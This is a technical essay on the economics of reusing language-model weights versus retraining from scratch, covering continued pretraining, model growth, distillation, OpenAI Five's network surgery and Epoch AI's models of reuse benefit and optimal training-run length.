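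Synthetic text, which a model writes or rephrases, extends the supply of training data further. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), based on more than 1,000 trained models, found that a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Training on only rephrased text was no faster than training on natural text, and mixtures containing model-generated textbooks showed signs of "model collapse", in which training on model output degrades later models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a data company with a commercial interest in the result, reports training up to 7.7x faster than on open web text.

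It isn't clear whether these savings hold for larger models. Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrasing stops helping models of 7 billion parameters or more, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found larger gains at 1.5 billion parameters than at 300 million. Differences between the models that wrote the synthetic text may partly explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues used one with 1.7 billion parameters, while the *megadocs* experiment used one with 8 billion, which could pass on knowledge from its own much larger training set. A frontier developer can't count on that benefit. If synthetic text does work, the developer can also use it to train an existing model further.

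### When more compute stops helping

With a fixed pool of text, there comes a point where neither a larger model nor more passes will lower the loss. Chai and Xiong estimate that for a billion unique tokens, this happens at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. For half a billion tokens, it happens at about a quarter of that compute. The largest useful run is therefore roughly

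C = 10U²

where U is the number of unique tokens. Extending this rule to frontier runs stretches it by a factor of thousands in tokens, so it gives only orders of magnitude. A developer with nothing but the 3.8-trillion-token filtered corpus would reach the limit at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. With 30 trillion unique tokens, the limit would be 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and with 100 trillion it would be 10²⁹. If the largest runs have kept to their trend and reached 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with 30 trillion unique tokens has less than a doubling left before extra compute is wasted. Better methods or useful synthetic data would raise the limit.

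A shortage of text doesn't necessarily favour keeping the old model, because a small model may have little left to learn from more text. Qin and colleagues fit a law that divides the reducible loss into a part due to model size and a part due to the amount of data. With their constants, MAI-Base-1's limit of 34.7 billion active parameters adds about 0.21 to its loss, and its limit of 30 trillion training tokens adds about 0.02. Doubling the active parameters would cut the loss by about 0.04, more than unlimited extra text of the same kind could. The constants come from models with at most 600 million parameters and no mixture-of-experts layers, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter has probably learned most of what a model of its size can learn from ordinary text.

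## Which improvements an existing model can take on

A developer that finds a better way to train models can sometimes apply it to an existing model. Training changes the numbers in a network's weight matrices, but not the matrices' size or arrangement. An existing model can therefore take on an improvement that only requires different numbers, such as better data. If the improvement requires a different arrangement, the developer has to start from random weights or convert the old ones to fit, a procedure sometimes called surgery.

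### Changes that fit the old network

New data is the simplest improvement to add, because the model keeps predicting text with the same matrices. Developers sometimes change the data partway through a run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The developers trained that model on 7 trillion tokens, changed the mixture of text, and trained it on another 8 trillion. At the switch, they gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps to keep the model stable.

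An existing model can take on new post-training methods just as easily. A better grader or a harder set of problems changes how the algorithm adjusts the weights, but the network's architecture stays the same.

An existing model can learn to handle longer passages because the network applies the same weights to every token, so no matrix has to grow with the passage. But the model also needs each token's position. Many models encode it by rotating some of the numbers that represent a token through an angle that grows along the passage. A model trained only on short passages can't reliably tell distant positions apart. To correct this, developers slow the rotation by raising a constant called the base, then train the model on longer documents until it adjusts.

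The *K2-Horizon* team extended its largest model's context window from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000 in three steps, raising the base from 500,000 to 10 million. Training at lengths of 128,000 tokens and above used about 820 billion tokens, or 5% as many as pretraining. Other teams have used fewer. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports that 50 billion training tokens were enough for each stage of an extension to 256,000 tokens, and Tu and colleagues list budgets from 20 billion to 800 billion for other models.

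Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to process a passage grows faster than its length. A developer that wants to process long passages with less computation may want a different attention design, which is much harder to add to a finished model.

### Changes that alter the network

An attention layer uses separate matrices to identify relevant earlier tokens and to extract information from them. A new design can change the number or size of these matrices, and then the old weights no longer fit. One 36-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model replaces the matrix that extracts information with 64 smaller experts and uses four of them for each token. A developer could try to build those experts from an old model's single matrix, but training never divided that matrix into 64 useful parts.

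Some attention changes are easier to add to an existing model. The same 36-billion-parameter model has a gate that scales the output of each attention layer up or down. The gate's formula gives a value of one when its input is zero, so the gate has almost no effect at first. In principle, a developer could add such a gate to a trained network without disturbing its predictions, although the *K2-Horizon* model was trained from scratch.

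Changing the layout of experts raises a similar problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router and the experts are trained together, so changing the number of experts leaves the router with the wrong number of outputs. A developer can convert a dense model through upcycling, which copies one of the dense model's blocks into every expert and adds a new router. The experts start out identical and have to learn to specialize. A better layout can make a model much more efficient. The 36-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model nearly matches its developer's dense 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, with about one-seventh as many active parameters.

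A new tokenizer fits the old matrices badly for a different reason. For each token, a model stores one list of numbers to represent it as input and another to predict it as output. When a new tokenizer splits text differently, many of these lists no longer correspond to a token. The lists are a small part of the network, with 3.1 billion of the 379 billion weights in the largest *K2-Horizon* model. But the other layers were trained on text split the old way, so replacing the lists alone isn't enough.

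Increasing a model's size is the most direct obstacle to reusing it, because the larger model has weights that the old one lacks. Developers can expand the old network and give the new weights starting values, but the benefit depends on how much they enlarge the network and how long they train it afterwards.

### Continued pretraining, step by step

When the network stays the same, the main difficulty is teaching it new material without erasing the old. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested how well this can work. They pretrained models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, then continued on 300 billion from SlimPajama, a newer collection of similar English text. For comparison, they trained models of the same design from scratch on both collections together.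 In a harder test, they used 200 billion tokens of German as the new data for the smaller model.

The first step is to raise the learning rate, which had fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. At that rate, the models learned less from the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues brought it back to its peak over the first 1% of the new training steps. An earlier paper, *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), had studied this "re-warming" on a model with 410 million parameters.

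Larger steps also disrupt what the model has already learned. When the smaller model moved to SlimPajama, its loss on the Pile temporarily rose by 0.35. It rose by 0.1 even when training continued on the Pile, so new data was not the only cause. A slower warm-up reduced the initial rise but made little difference after 50 billion tokens.

The next step is to replay some of the old data alongside the new, which reduces forgetting. Without replay, training the smaller model on German raised its loss on the Pile from 2.17 to 3.56. When a quarter of the training tokens came from the Pile, its loss on the Pile ended at 2.33, and its loss on German was only slightly worse, at 1.16 instead of 1.11. For the smaller shift to SlimPajama, 5% replay was enough.

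Finally, the developer lowers the learning rate again, so that the model can settle. Models whose rate stayed at the peak learned the new data less well. With all three steps in place, the larger model came close to the one trained from scratch:

| Training of the 9.6-billion-parameter model | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.5 |
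| Pile, then SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7 |
| Both together, from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0 |

The update took half as much compute as training on everything again. But the averages hide a large gap on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where the updated model scored 28.8 and the retrained one 37.8. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited training data caused the gap, and they point out that another team later used their methods and saw its MMLU score improve. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they can't rule out chance.

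The old and new models had the same design, so these results show that an existing model can absorb better data, but not that it can keep up with a competitor whose design has also improved. There may also be a limit to how much new data an existing model can absorb. The experiment kept the original tokenizer, which, according to the paper, could become a bottleneck as new material moves further from the text the tokenizer was built on.

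### Avoiding the spike

Developers have since found ways to avoid much of the disturbance. One is to keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and save the weights before the final decay. To update the model, the developer goes back to those weights, continues training at the same rate, and lowers the rate only to produce a finished model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such a schedule worked about as well as the usual one on their smaller model, but they didn't test it with a change of data. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports that the constant schedule worked better than the usual one when the data changed.

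Developers now use close variants of this method for much larger runs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run that held the learning rate constant for about 20 trillion tokens before lowering it. For five of its six models, the *K2-Horizon* team ended pretraining at the peak rate and averaged the last few sets of weights, which has much the same effect as lowering the rate. It then started mid-training at the peak rate again and lowered it during that stage. In 2024, DeepSeek resumed training DeepSeek-V2 from weights saved before the rate was lowered, and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens. A developer that saves such weights can decide later whether to continue training the model or start again from scratch.

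Replay is also still widely used and often effective, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replay made learning more stable when Llama-type models were trained on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Some replay is unplanned, because new web crawls revisit old pages. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30% to 40% of the addresses were new.

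Updating a model still makes it forget some of what it knew. Across 191 comparisons, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained, though its total usually rose. The learning rate also forced a compromise. For a model with a billion parameters, recall of news facts was best at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and collapsed at higher rates, while scores on general tests were still rising at 3 × 10⁻⁴. A developer planning a long series of updates has to manage this trade-off each time.

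### Growing a model

The traditional way to enlarge a network is to build a larger one that computes exactly what the old one does, then train it further. Suppose a neuron produces 3 and passes it on through a weight of 4, contributing 12 to the next layer. The developer can add a copy of the neuron and change both outgoing weights to 2. Each copy now contributes 6, so the total is still 12. Exact copies would receive the same adjustments in training, so the developer usually adds a little noise to let them learn different things. The developer can also make a network deeper by stacking copies of its layers.

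*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a cruder method worked better: multiplying the old weights by 0.4, filling the new positions with zeros, and adding noise everywhere. The enlarged network at first performed worse than the small one, but soon recovered and then learned faster than one grown by careful copying. The team trained language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters and widened their layers without adding new ones.

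The method was most reliable when the model doubled in size. When the model grew by more than that, the old weights made up less of the network and the advantage shrank, until training from scratch worked just as well. The benefit also faded as training went on, and was most dependable up to about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers that train on hundreds of tokens per parameter are well outside that range. Mallik and colleagues note that model growth is still largely absent from production, despite years of research.

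### Why long training makes reuse harder

Growth and continued pretraining also become less effective the longer the first model has trained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs. They trained small models on web text, then either continued on code or mathematics or enlarged the models and continued on web text. Their results fit the formula

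L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−(α₂ − α₃ ln D₁)) + E

where L is the final loss, D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The other symbols are constants. More training in the first stage gives the second a better starting point, so the loss is lower to begin with. But it also reduces the exponent on D₂, so each further doubling of the second stage removes a smaller fraction of the loss that training can remove.

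The constants vary between experiments. In one example from Liew and Kato, the exponent would reach zero if the first stage ran to about 10¹⁷ tokens. With those constants, lengthening the first stage from 3 trillion to 30 trillion tokens would reduce the exponent by about a fifth. This is only an illustration, because their models had at most a billion parameters and they expect the formula to fail well before 10¹⁷ tokens.

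They also compared a model grown from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The grown model was ahead after a short second stage, but the new one overtook it as training continued, even though the comparison favored the grown model by ignoring the compute already spent on the old one.

Replaying old data didn't remove the effect, and neither did starting from weights saved before the final decay. An earlier study by Liew, Kato and another colleague found a similar pattern in models converted from dense networks to mixtures of experts. The cause is uncertain, but they observed that models with longer first stages had larger gradients when the second stage began. They suggest that these models' weights had settled in a steep region, where further changes are difficult.

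Long pretraining may also make post-training less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

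To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, had a similar effect. Smaller changes did less damage but limited how much the model could learn.

Frontier models may still be able to take much more post-training. Longer pretraining led to worse results after post-training in OLMo-1B, at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, but not in OLMo-7B, which was trained on about 430. Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1 was trained on 865 tokens per active parameter, which is between the two, but only 31 per total parameter. Springer and colleagues studied dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it isn't clear which count matters. The 7-billion-parameter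 K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter and still beat models of similar size on most benchmarks after post-training. It might have done better with less pretraining, but the harm can't have been severe.

### Passing on knowledge without weights

Distillation avoids the difficulties of inherited weights because the new model has its own. Developers can train it to match the probabilities that the old model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually follows. This is easiest if both models use the same tokenizer. Developers can also train the new model on text the old one writes, and then the models' tokenizers and designs don't need to match.

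Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, compares distillation with reusing weights. It cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which a new model taught by an older one reached a baseline level in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. Barnett argues that distillation is better over many generations, because a model that inherits weights also inherits an older design that may learn more slowly. The report represents this handicap with β, the transferable share, which is the fraction of new gains in algorithmic efficiency that an existing model can use.

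With distillation, the new model still has to relearn what the old one knew. It saves the most training while the new model is catching up to the old one, but a frontier developer wants to go well beyond that level. However, a developer can keep using its old models to prepare data even if the new model doesn't start from their weights, so a restart wastes less of the earlier investment than it seems to. Synthetic text already makes up a large part of some pretraining sets, including about 10 trillion tokens in the data for *K2-Horizon*.

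### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI modified the same model for ten months and then trained a replacement from scratch. The model, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training, which ran from June 2018 to April 2019. Its network had 159 million parameters and learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

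While the model trained, the team revised the network and the training method, and gave the model control over more parts of the game. The team also had to adapt to new versions of the game with different rules, released by its publisher, Valve. It moved to one of these versions only eight days before the match against OG, far too late to train a new model.

So the team used surgery. After each change, it built a network that suited the new conditions and played as well as the old one, then continued training. It preserved the old network's behaviour exactly where it could, much as a developer does when copying neurons to enlarge a model, and approximated that behaviour where it couldn't. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed.

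After the match, the team trained a second model, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game, network and training code throughout. Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP), about 20% of the 770 used for OpenAI Five. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped. Berner and colleagues say that Rerun took two months, although the start and end dates they give are only 25 days apart.

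Rerun's success doesn't show that the team should have restarted early, because its design and settings came from ten months of experiments on OpenAI Five and nobody could have trained it in June 2018. If the team had restarted after every change, twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. With as much compute per restart as Rerun, they would also have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times as much as OpenAI Five. The team did well to modify the old model while the design was changing and to restart once it had settled. The single restart added about a fifth to the total compute and produced a much stronger player.

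OpenAI Five levelled off at a skill that Rerun later surpassed, which suggests that the old weights held it back. Rerun also used less compute, but the difference doesn't measure how much the old weights mattered, because the original run also used compute on abandoned settings and older versions of the game. Berner and colleagues conclude that they did not yet know how to continue such a long run without hurting the final result. Still, they had only one run of each kind, and earlier training may hold back a model that learns a changing game more than one that always predicts text.

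Developers of language models can also get some of this hindsight before a large run. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, used small models to choose its learning rates and data mixture. The case for a restart is stronger when such experiments reveal several improvements that the old network can't take on and that the developer doesn't expect to replace soon.

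## The arithmetic of starting again versus continuing

OpenAI's Dota team could compare a modified model with a fresh one only after training both. A language model developer has to choose before training, so it needs a common unit for comparing the two options. Matthew Barnett's 2023 model for Epoch AI uses compute as that unit. When a new model inherits something from a predecessor, the benefit of reuse is the compute a run from scratch would have needed to reach the same performance, divided by the compute the developer actually used.

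### Learning from an old model

Suppose each new model starts from random weights but learns partly from its predecessor's outputs. Barnett writes

A_n = C_n + αA_(n−1)

Here C_n is the compute that generation n uses, and A_n is the compute that a run from scratch would need to match that generation. The re-use efficiency α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the predecessor's value that the new model inherits. It is unrelated to the α in scaling laws.

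If each generation uses r times as much compute as the last, the previous model adds α/r for every unit of new compute, the one before it adds (α/r)², and so on. Over many generations, the benefit approaches

A_n / C_n = 1 + α/r + (α/r)² + … = r/(r − α)

With perfect reuse (α = 1) and compute growing 4.2x per generation, the benefit is 1.24x for the second model and 1.29x for the third, and it never passes 1.31x. Barnett assumes one generation a year and gives this upper limit for four growth rates:

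| What grows | Growth a year | Largest benefit of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 4.1x |
| Hardware and algorithmic efficiency | 3.3x | 1.4x |
| Training compute | 4.2x | 1.3x |
| Training compute and algorithmic efficiency | 10.5x | 1.1x |

The benefit is small in the last two rows because the old runs are small compared with the new one. If compute grows 4.2x a year, a developer would get the same 1.3x by waiting a little over two months. Reuse matters much more when a developer spends the same amount each year and gains compute only from cheaper hardware, because its past runs together used about three times as much compute as its current one.

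The result also depends on how often the developer trains a new model. If compute grows 4.2x a year, it grows about 2x in six months. Perfect reuse would be worth almost 2x with six months between models, but 1.13x with 18 months between them.

Perfect reuse is an upper bound, and there is little evidence on the value of α. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) used a small language model to teach a larger one during the early part of pretraining. The larger model matched a normally trained one in less than 70% of the steps, so the teacher replaced at least 30% of the training. If training the teacher took a third as much compute as the full run, α would be at least 0.9. A smaller teacher could imply an α above 1, but Barnett's model caps α at 1. These figures ignore the compute used to run the teacher.

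### Continuing from the old weights

For a developer that keeps the old weights, Barnett uses a different equation:

A_n = βP_nC_n + A_(n−1)

P_n is algorithmic efficiency relative to the first generation, and β is the transferable share. All of A_(n−1) carries over, because the model doesn't have to relearn anything, but new compute is worth only a fraction β of what it would be in a run from scratch.

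Barnett doesn't give a rule for when to restart, but one follows from the equation. Let the old model's effective compute be 1. The developer has a new budget c, measured in the same units, and its methods are now P times as efficient. A model trained from scratch would have effective compute of Pc. Continuing would give βPc + 1. A restart wins when Pc is greater than βPc + 1, or

(1 − β)Pc > 1

The left side is the value the old network can't use, and the right side is the value a restart throws away. Suppose β is 0.8 and the developer has three times its old budget. If its methods are 1.5 times as efficient as before, a restart gives 4.5 and continuing gives 4.6. If they are 3 times as efficient, a restart gives 9 and continuing gives 8.2.

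The rule explains why a developer can update a model often and restart rarely. When P is 3, an update with a tenth of the old budget raises the old model's effective compute from 1 to 1.24, while a new model trained on the same budget would reach only 0.3. Methods would have to become 50 times as efficient before a restart on that budget made sense.

A developer that has continued the same model for many generations faces a similar threshold. If effective compute grows by a factor R per generation, a fresh model is better when β is below 1 − 1/R. For yearly generations, this threshold is about 0.90 at Barnett's fastest growth rate and 0.70 at growth of 3.3x per year. Barnett's 2023 report concludes that developers are unlikely to reuse weights for more than a few generations, if at all.

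### Turning the rule into a date

If budgets and algorithmic efficiency grow steadily, the rule gives a break-even date. Let g be the natural logarithm of the factor by which Pc grows each year. Starting from Pc = 1 when the developer trained the old model, Pc reaches 1/(1 − β) after

t = ln(1/(1 − β)) / g

Take β = 0.8, algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, and a budget that also grows 3x a year, about as fast as OpenAI's compute spending according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Then Pc grows 9x a year, g is 2.20, and t is 1.61/2.20, or 0.73 years. The table gives this date and others in months, all with efficiency growing 3x a year:

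| Transferable share (β) | Required growth in Pc | Flat budget | Budget growing 3x a year | Budget growing 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5x | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10x | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20x | 33 | 16 | 13 |

With a flat budget, the wait is exactly twice as long as with a budget growing 3x a year, because better methods are then the only reason to restart. Errors in β matter more as β approaches 1. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, halves 1 − β, the part that the old model can't use.

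The dates assume that the developer does no further training on the old model. If it does, a restart has more effective compute to replace. Doubling the old model's effective compute delays the break-even date by about four months when budget and efficiency both grow 3x a year, and by almost eight months when the budget is flat.

Near the break-even date, restarting and continuing give similar results. With β = 0.8 and both growing 3x a year, a restart after a year is worth 9 and continuing is worth 8.2. Ordinary growth in effective compute would make up that 10% difference in about two weeks. However long the developer waits, its new model can't be more than 1.25x ahead of a continued one, because continued training can always capture 80% of the new methods' value. A developer could therefore restart several months early or late for other reasons and lose little. Barnett notes, however,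 that if better models speed up AI research, even a small lead could be worth more than the equation implies.

### The backlog of unused improvements

If β is constant, the equation doesn't imply Barnett's claim that the penalty for keeping an old design compounds as methods improve. With β = 0.8 and effective compute growing 10.5x per generation, a model that the developer never restarts settles at about 88% of the effective compute of a fresh one. The value it can't use keeps growing, but only in proportion to effective compute.

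The penalty compounds only if β falls as the design ages. That seems more realistic, since each new architecture leaves an old network further behind. In the extreme case, the old model can use every gain from data but no other gains. Data accounts for about two thirds of the logarithm of total progress, P, so the old model's efficiency is P^(2/3) and β is P^(−1/3). If P grows 3x a year, β falls from 1 to 0.69 after one year and 0.48 after two.

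In this example, the gains that the old model misses amount to 3x after three years. Users get none of them until the developer restarts, and then they get them all at once, along with whatever the larger budget adds. Progress in base models can therefore look slow for years and then jump, even if researchers have been making discoveries at a steady rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a similar explanation for the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

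If β falls, the break-even rule becomes (P − P^(2/3))c > 1, which puts the break-even date at about 8 months if the budget grows 3x a year and 13 months if it is flat. These dates are a little earlier than those for a constant β of 0.8, and the penalty for missing them keeps rising.

### How well anyone knows the transferable share

Nobody has published a measurement of β for a frontier model. To measure it, a developer would have to spend the same large budget twice, once on continuing its old model and once on training a new one with its latest methods, and it has little reason to do both. Barnett chose values for β to see how the equation behaved, and warned that re-use efficiency may vary with scale and algorithmic progress.

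OpenAI Five is the closest example to a large test. Berner and colleagues trained Rerun with only about a fifth of the original run's compute. In Barnett's terms, the original run's compute was therefore worth, on average, less than a fifth of what it would have been worth under the final methods. That average reflects both the team's weaker early methods and the old weights. If β was 0.8, the methods averaged less than a quarter of their final efficiency. A lower β with better early methods would also fit the result, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributed.

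Even the definition of β makes a difference. The equation multiplies all new compute by β, so with β = 0.8 the old model wastes a fifth of its additional training even when nobody has invented anything new. If β applied only to the improvement since the old model's training, the rule would be

(1 − β)(P − 1)c > 1

The break-even date for β = 0.8 would then move from 9 months to 11 with a growing budget and from 18 to 20 with a flat one. The original version may still be a reasonable approximation, because long training can make a model harder to improve even when the methods stay the same.

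### Whether old and new training add up

The equation for continuing from old weights also assumes that old and new training add together. Under this assumption, the old training is worth the same whether the new run is short or long, so its share of the total shrinks as budgets grow. Experiments on smaller models suggest the relationship is more complicated than simple addition.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much extra data a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one after fine-tuning. They found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data. A similar effect in a large second run would undermine the restart rule. If old training made each unit of new compute worth m times as much, continuing would be better whenever βm was greater than 1, however large the budget. But the formula describes cases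 where new data is scarce, and a developer deciding whether to restart pretraining usually has trillions of new tokens.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, also settled on a formula in which the two stages multiply. Barnett took a 2.8-billion-parameter model at 15 points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each version on small samples from five datasets, and fitted

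L = (A·p^(−a) + G)·f^(−b) + E

Here L is the loss, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The transfer gap, G, is the part of the loss that would remain after unlimited pretraining and that fine-tuning data has to reduce. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies from an invented world. The value of old training therefore depends heavily on what the model has to learn next, and a single value of α or β can only be an average. However, G is an imperfect measure of how similar the new data is to the old. It was only 0.55 for a house cat's genome, which Barnett thinks is because the genome contains little that a model can learn.

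Liew and Kato examined the question with longer second stages. They compared several formulas for the final loss, and the one that added a separate term for each stage fitted worst in all eight setups. Its errors were 2.5 to 4.7 times those of their preferred formula, in which longer first-stage training weakens the effect of the second stage. This isn't a direct test of Barnett's assumption, because adding two terms in the loss is different from adding two amounts of compute.

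Liew and Kato's preferred formula contradicts Barnett's equation in one respect. If effective compute added up, a model with more earlier training would stay ahead of one with less after both received the same further training. Their formula instead predicts that the lead will vanish and then reverse. They looked for this reversal by enlarging a 15-million-parameter model and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

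The departures from simple addition move the break-even date in opposite directions. Restarting becomes worthwhile later if old training multiplies the value of new data, and sooner if long training makes a model harder to improve. The second effect should be strongest when the new run is largest. It is more relevant than the first to frontier developers because they train for a long time and have plenty of new data, but the experiments that support it only cover models with up to a billion parameters.

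## How long to wait before starting a run

The break-even rule treats a new model as available on the day the developer decides to train it, but a large pretraining run takes months. The developer makes most of its choices about chips and methods at the start of the run. If it waits, it can start with better chips and methods, but it has less time to train before any given date. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, calculates the run length that best balances the two.

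### The best run length before a deadline

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants a finished model by date T. It buys the chips and starts training at date S, so the run lasts L = T − S. While it waits, the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The total compute per dollar is

F = H₀·e^(gS)·(T − S)

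where H₀ is the computing power per dollar at the outset. A later start makes the exponential larger and the training time shorter. At the best start date, the derivative with respect to S is zero:

H₀·e^(gS)·[g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The bracket has to be zero, so T − S = 1/g, or

L = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that chips improve at a rate g of 0.281 a year, or about 2.3% a month. Waiting another month is therefore worthwhile as long as that month is less than 2.3% of the time left, which holds until about 43 months before the deadline. The best run length is therefore 3.6 years, regardless of the deadline or the developer's budget.

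Few developers work to a fixed deadline years away. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, and that the most compute-intensive model released in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. That is only true if the companies have similar budgets, since a company with three times the chips can choose a poor length and still train the most compute-intensive model. But the result still works as an upper limit without a fixed deadline, because a developer that also wants its model early would choose a shorter run.

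### Better chips, better methods and more money

A developer that waits can also expect better algorithms and a larger budget. The growth rates add up, so each one shortens the best run. Sevilla and colleagues used a rate of 0.54 for algorithmic efficiency (1.7x a year) and 1.03 for budgets (2.8x a year):

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate (g) | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
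| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with chips added mid-run | none | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI added the last case in May 2026. In the other rows, the developer buys all its chips on the first day, so it has a strong reason to wait for a larger budget. In practice, it can save a run and resume it on a bigger cluster. It can then buy chips as money comes in, whether or not the run has started, so the growing budget is no longer a reason to delay. If algorithms stopped improving, the best run length would go back to 3.6 years.

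Algorithms change the answer because the model assumes that the developer chooses its training recipe at the start and keeps it. Writing h, s and b for the growth rates of chips, algorithms and budget, the best length satisfies

(1 + s/(b + h))·hL + (sb/(b + h)²)·(e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

This equation has no simple solution, but it reduces to L = 1/h when s is zero. With the rates above, it gives 0.85 years (10.2 months), which is shorter than the 1.2 years for a fixed budget. When a cluster keeps growing, the first months contribute only a small part of the total compute, so the developer loses little by skipping them and can use a better recipe for the whole run.

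This model of how long to wait applies less well when developers rent chips. A developer that needs only a small share of the chips on the market can wait until shortly before its deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of them. Sevilla and colleagues did not study this case in depth, because they were interested in the largest runs.

Their weakest input was the rate of algorithmic progress. They took it from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach the same result fell 44-fold over seven years, and they suspected that some kinds of progress were faster.

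### The 2025 update

Epoch AI repeated the calculation in 2025 with algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.35x:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

L = 1/1.40 = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

The confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. With the chip figure held fixed, algorithmic progress of 2x a year gives 12.1 months, and 6x a year gives 5.7 months. The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year, would allow runs of 21 months.

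Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this update because developers can add chips mid-run. The case it later added to the 2022 report suggests that this made the estimated best run length too long, because when the recipe stays the same throughout the run, a growing budget shortens the best length even if the developer can add chips. With the growth in compute spending from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and the 2025 figures for chips and algorithms, the longer equation gives 6.6 months for OpenAI (3x a year) and 6.2 for Anthropic (4x). These estimates are rough, because a company's budget for its largest run may not grow as fast as its total compute spending.

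The exact optimum matters less than it might seem, because effective compute changes slowly near it. The next table compares runs that end on the same day, with the 2025 growth rates and a fixed budget:

| Run length | Effective compute, compared with the best run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer that trains for six months instead of 8.6 gives up only 6% of its effective compute, and it can finalize the design more than two months later. Even a three-month run reaches two thirds of the maximum effective compute.

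### Changing the recipe during the run

A developer can improve its recipe after training has started, so the assumption that it can't is too strict. For instance, the *K2-Horizon* team changed its data mixture halfway through pretraining. The effect on the best run length depends on how much algorithmic progress a developer can apply to a model that is already training.

Suppose it can use half, measured in logarithms. Growth of 3x a year then splits into two parts of √3, or 1.73x, each with a rate of 0.55. The developer has to wait for one part but gets the other whether or not it has started training. If the gains it adopts mid-run raise the value of the whole run, only chips and the other half of algorithmic progress give it a reason to wait:

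L = 1/(0.30 + 0.55) = 1.18 years = 14.1 months

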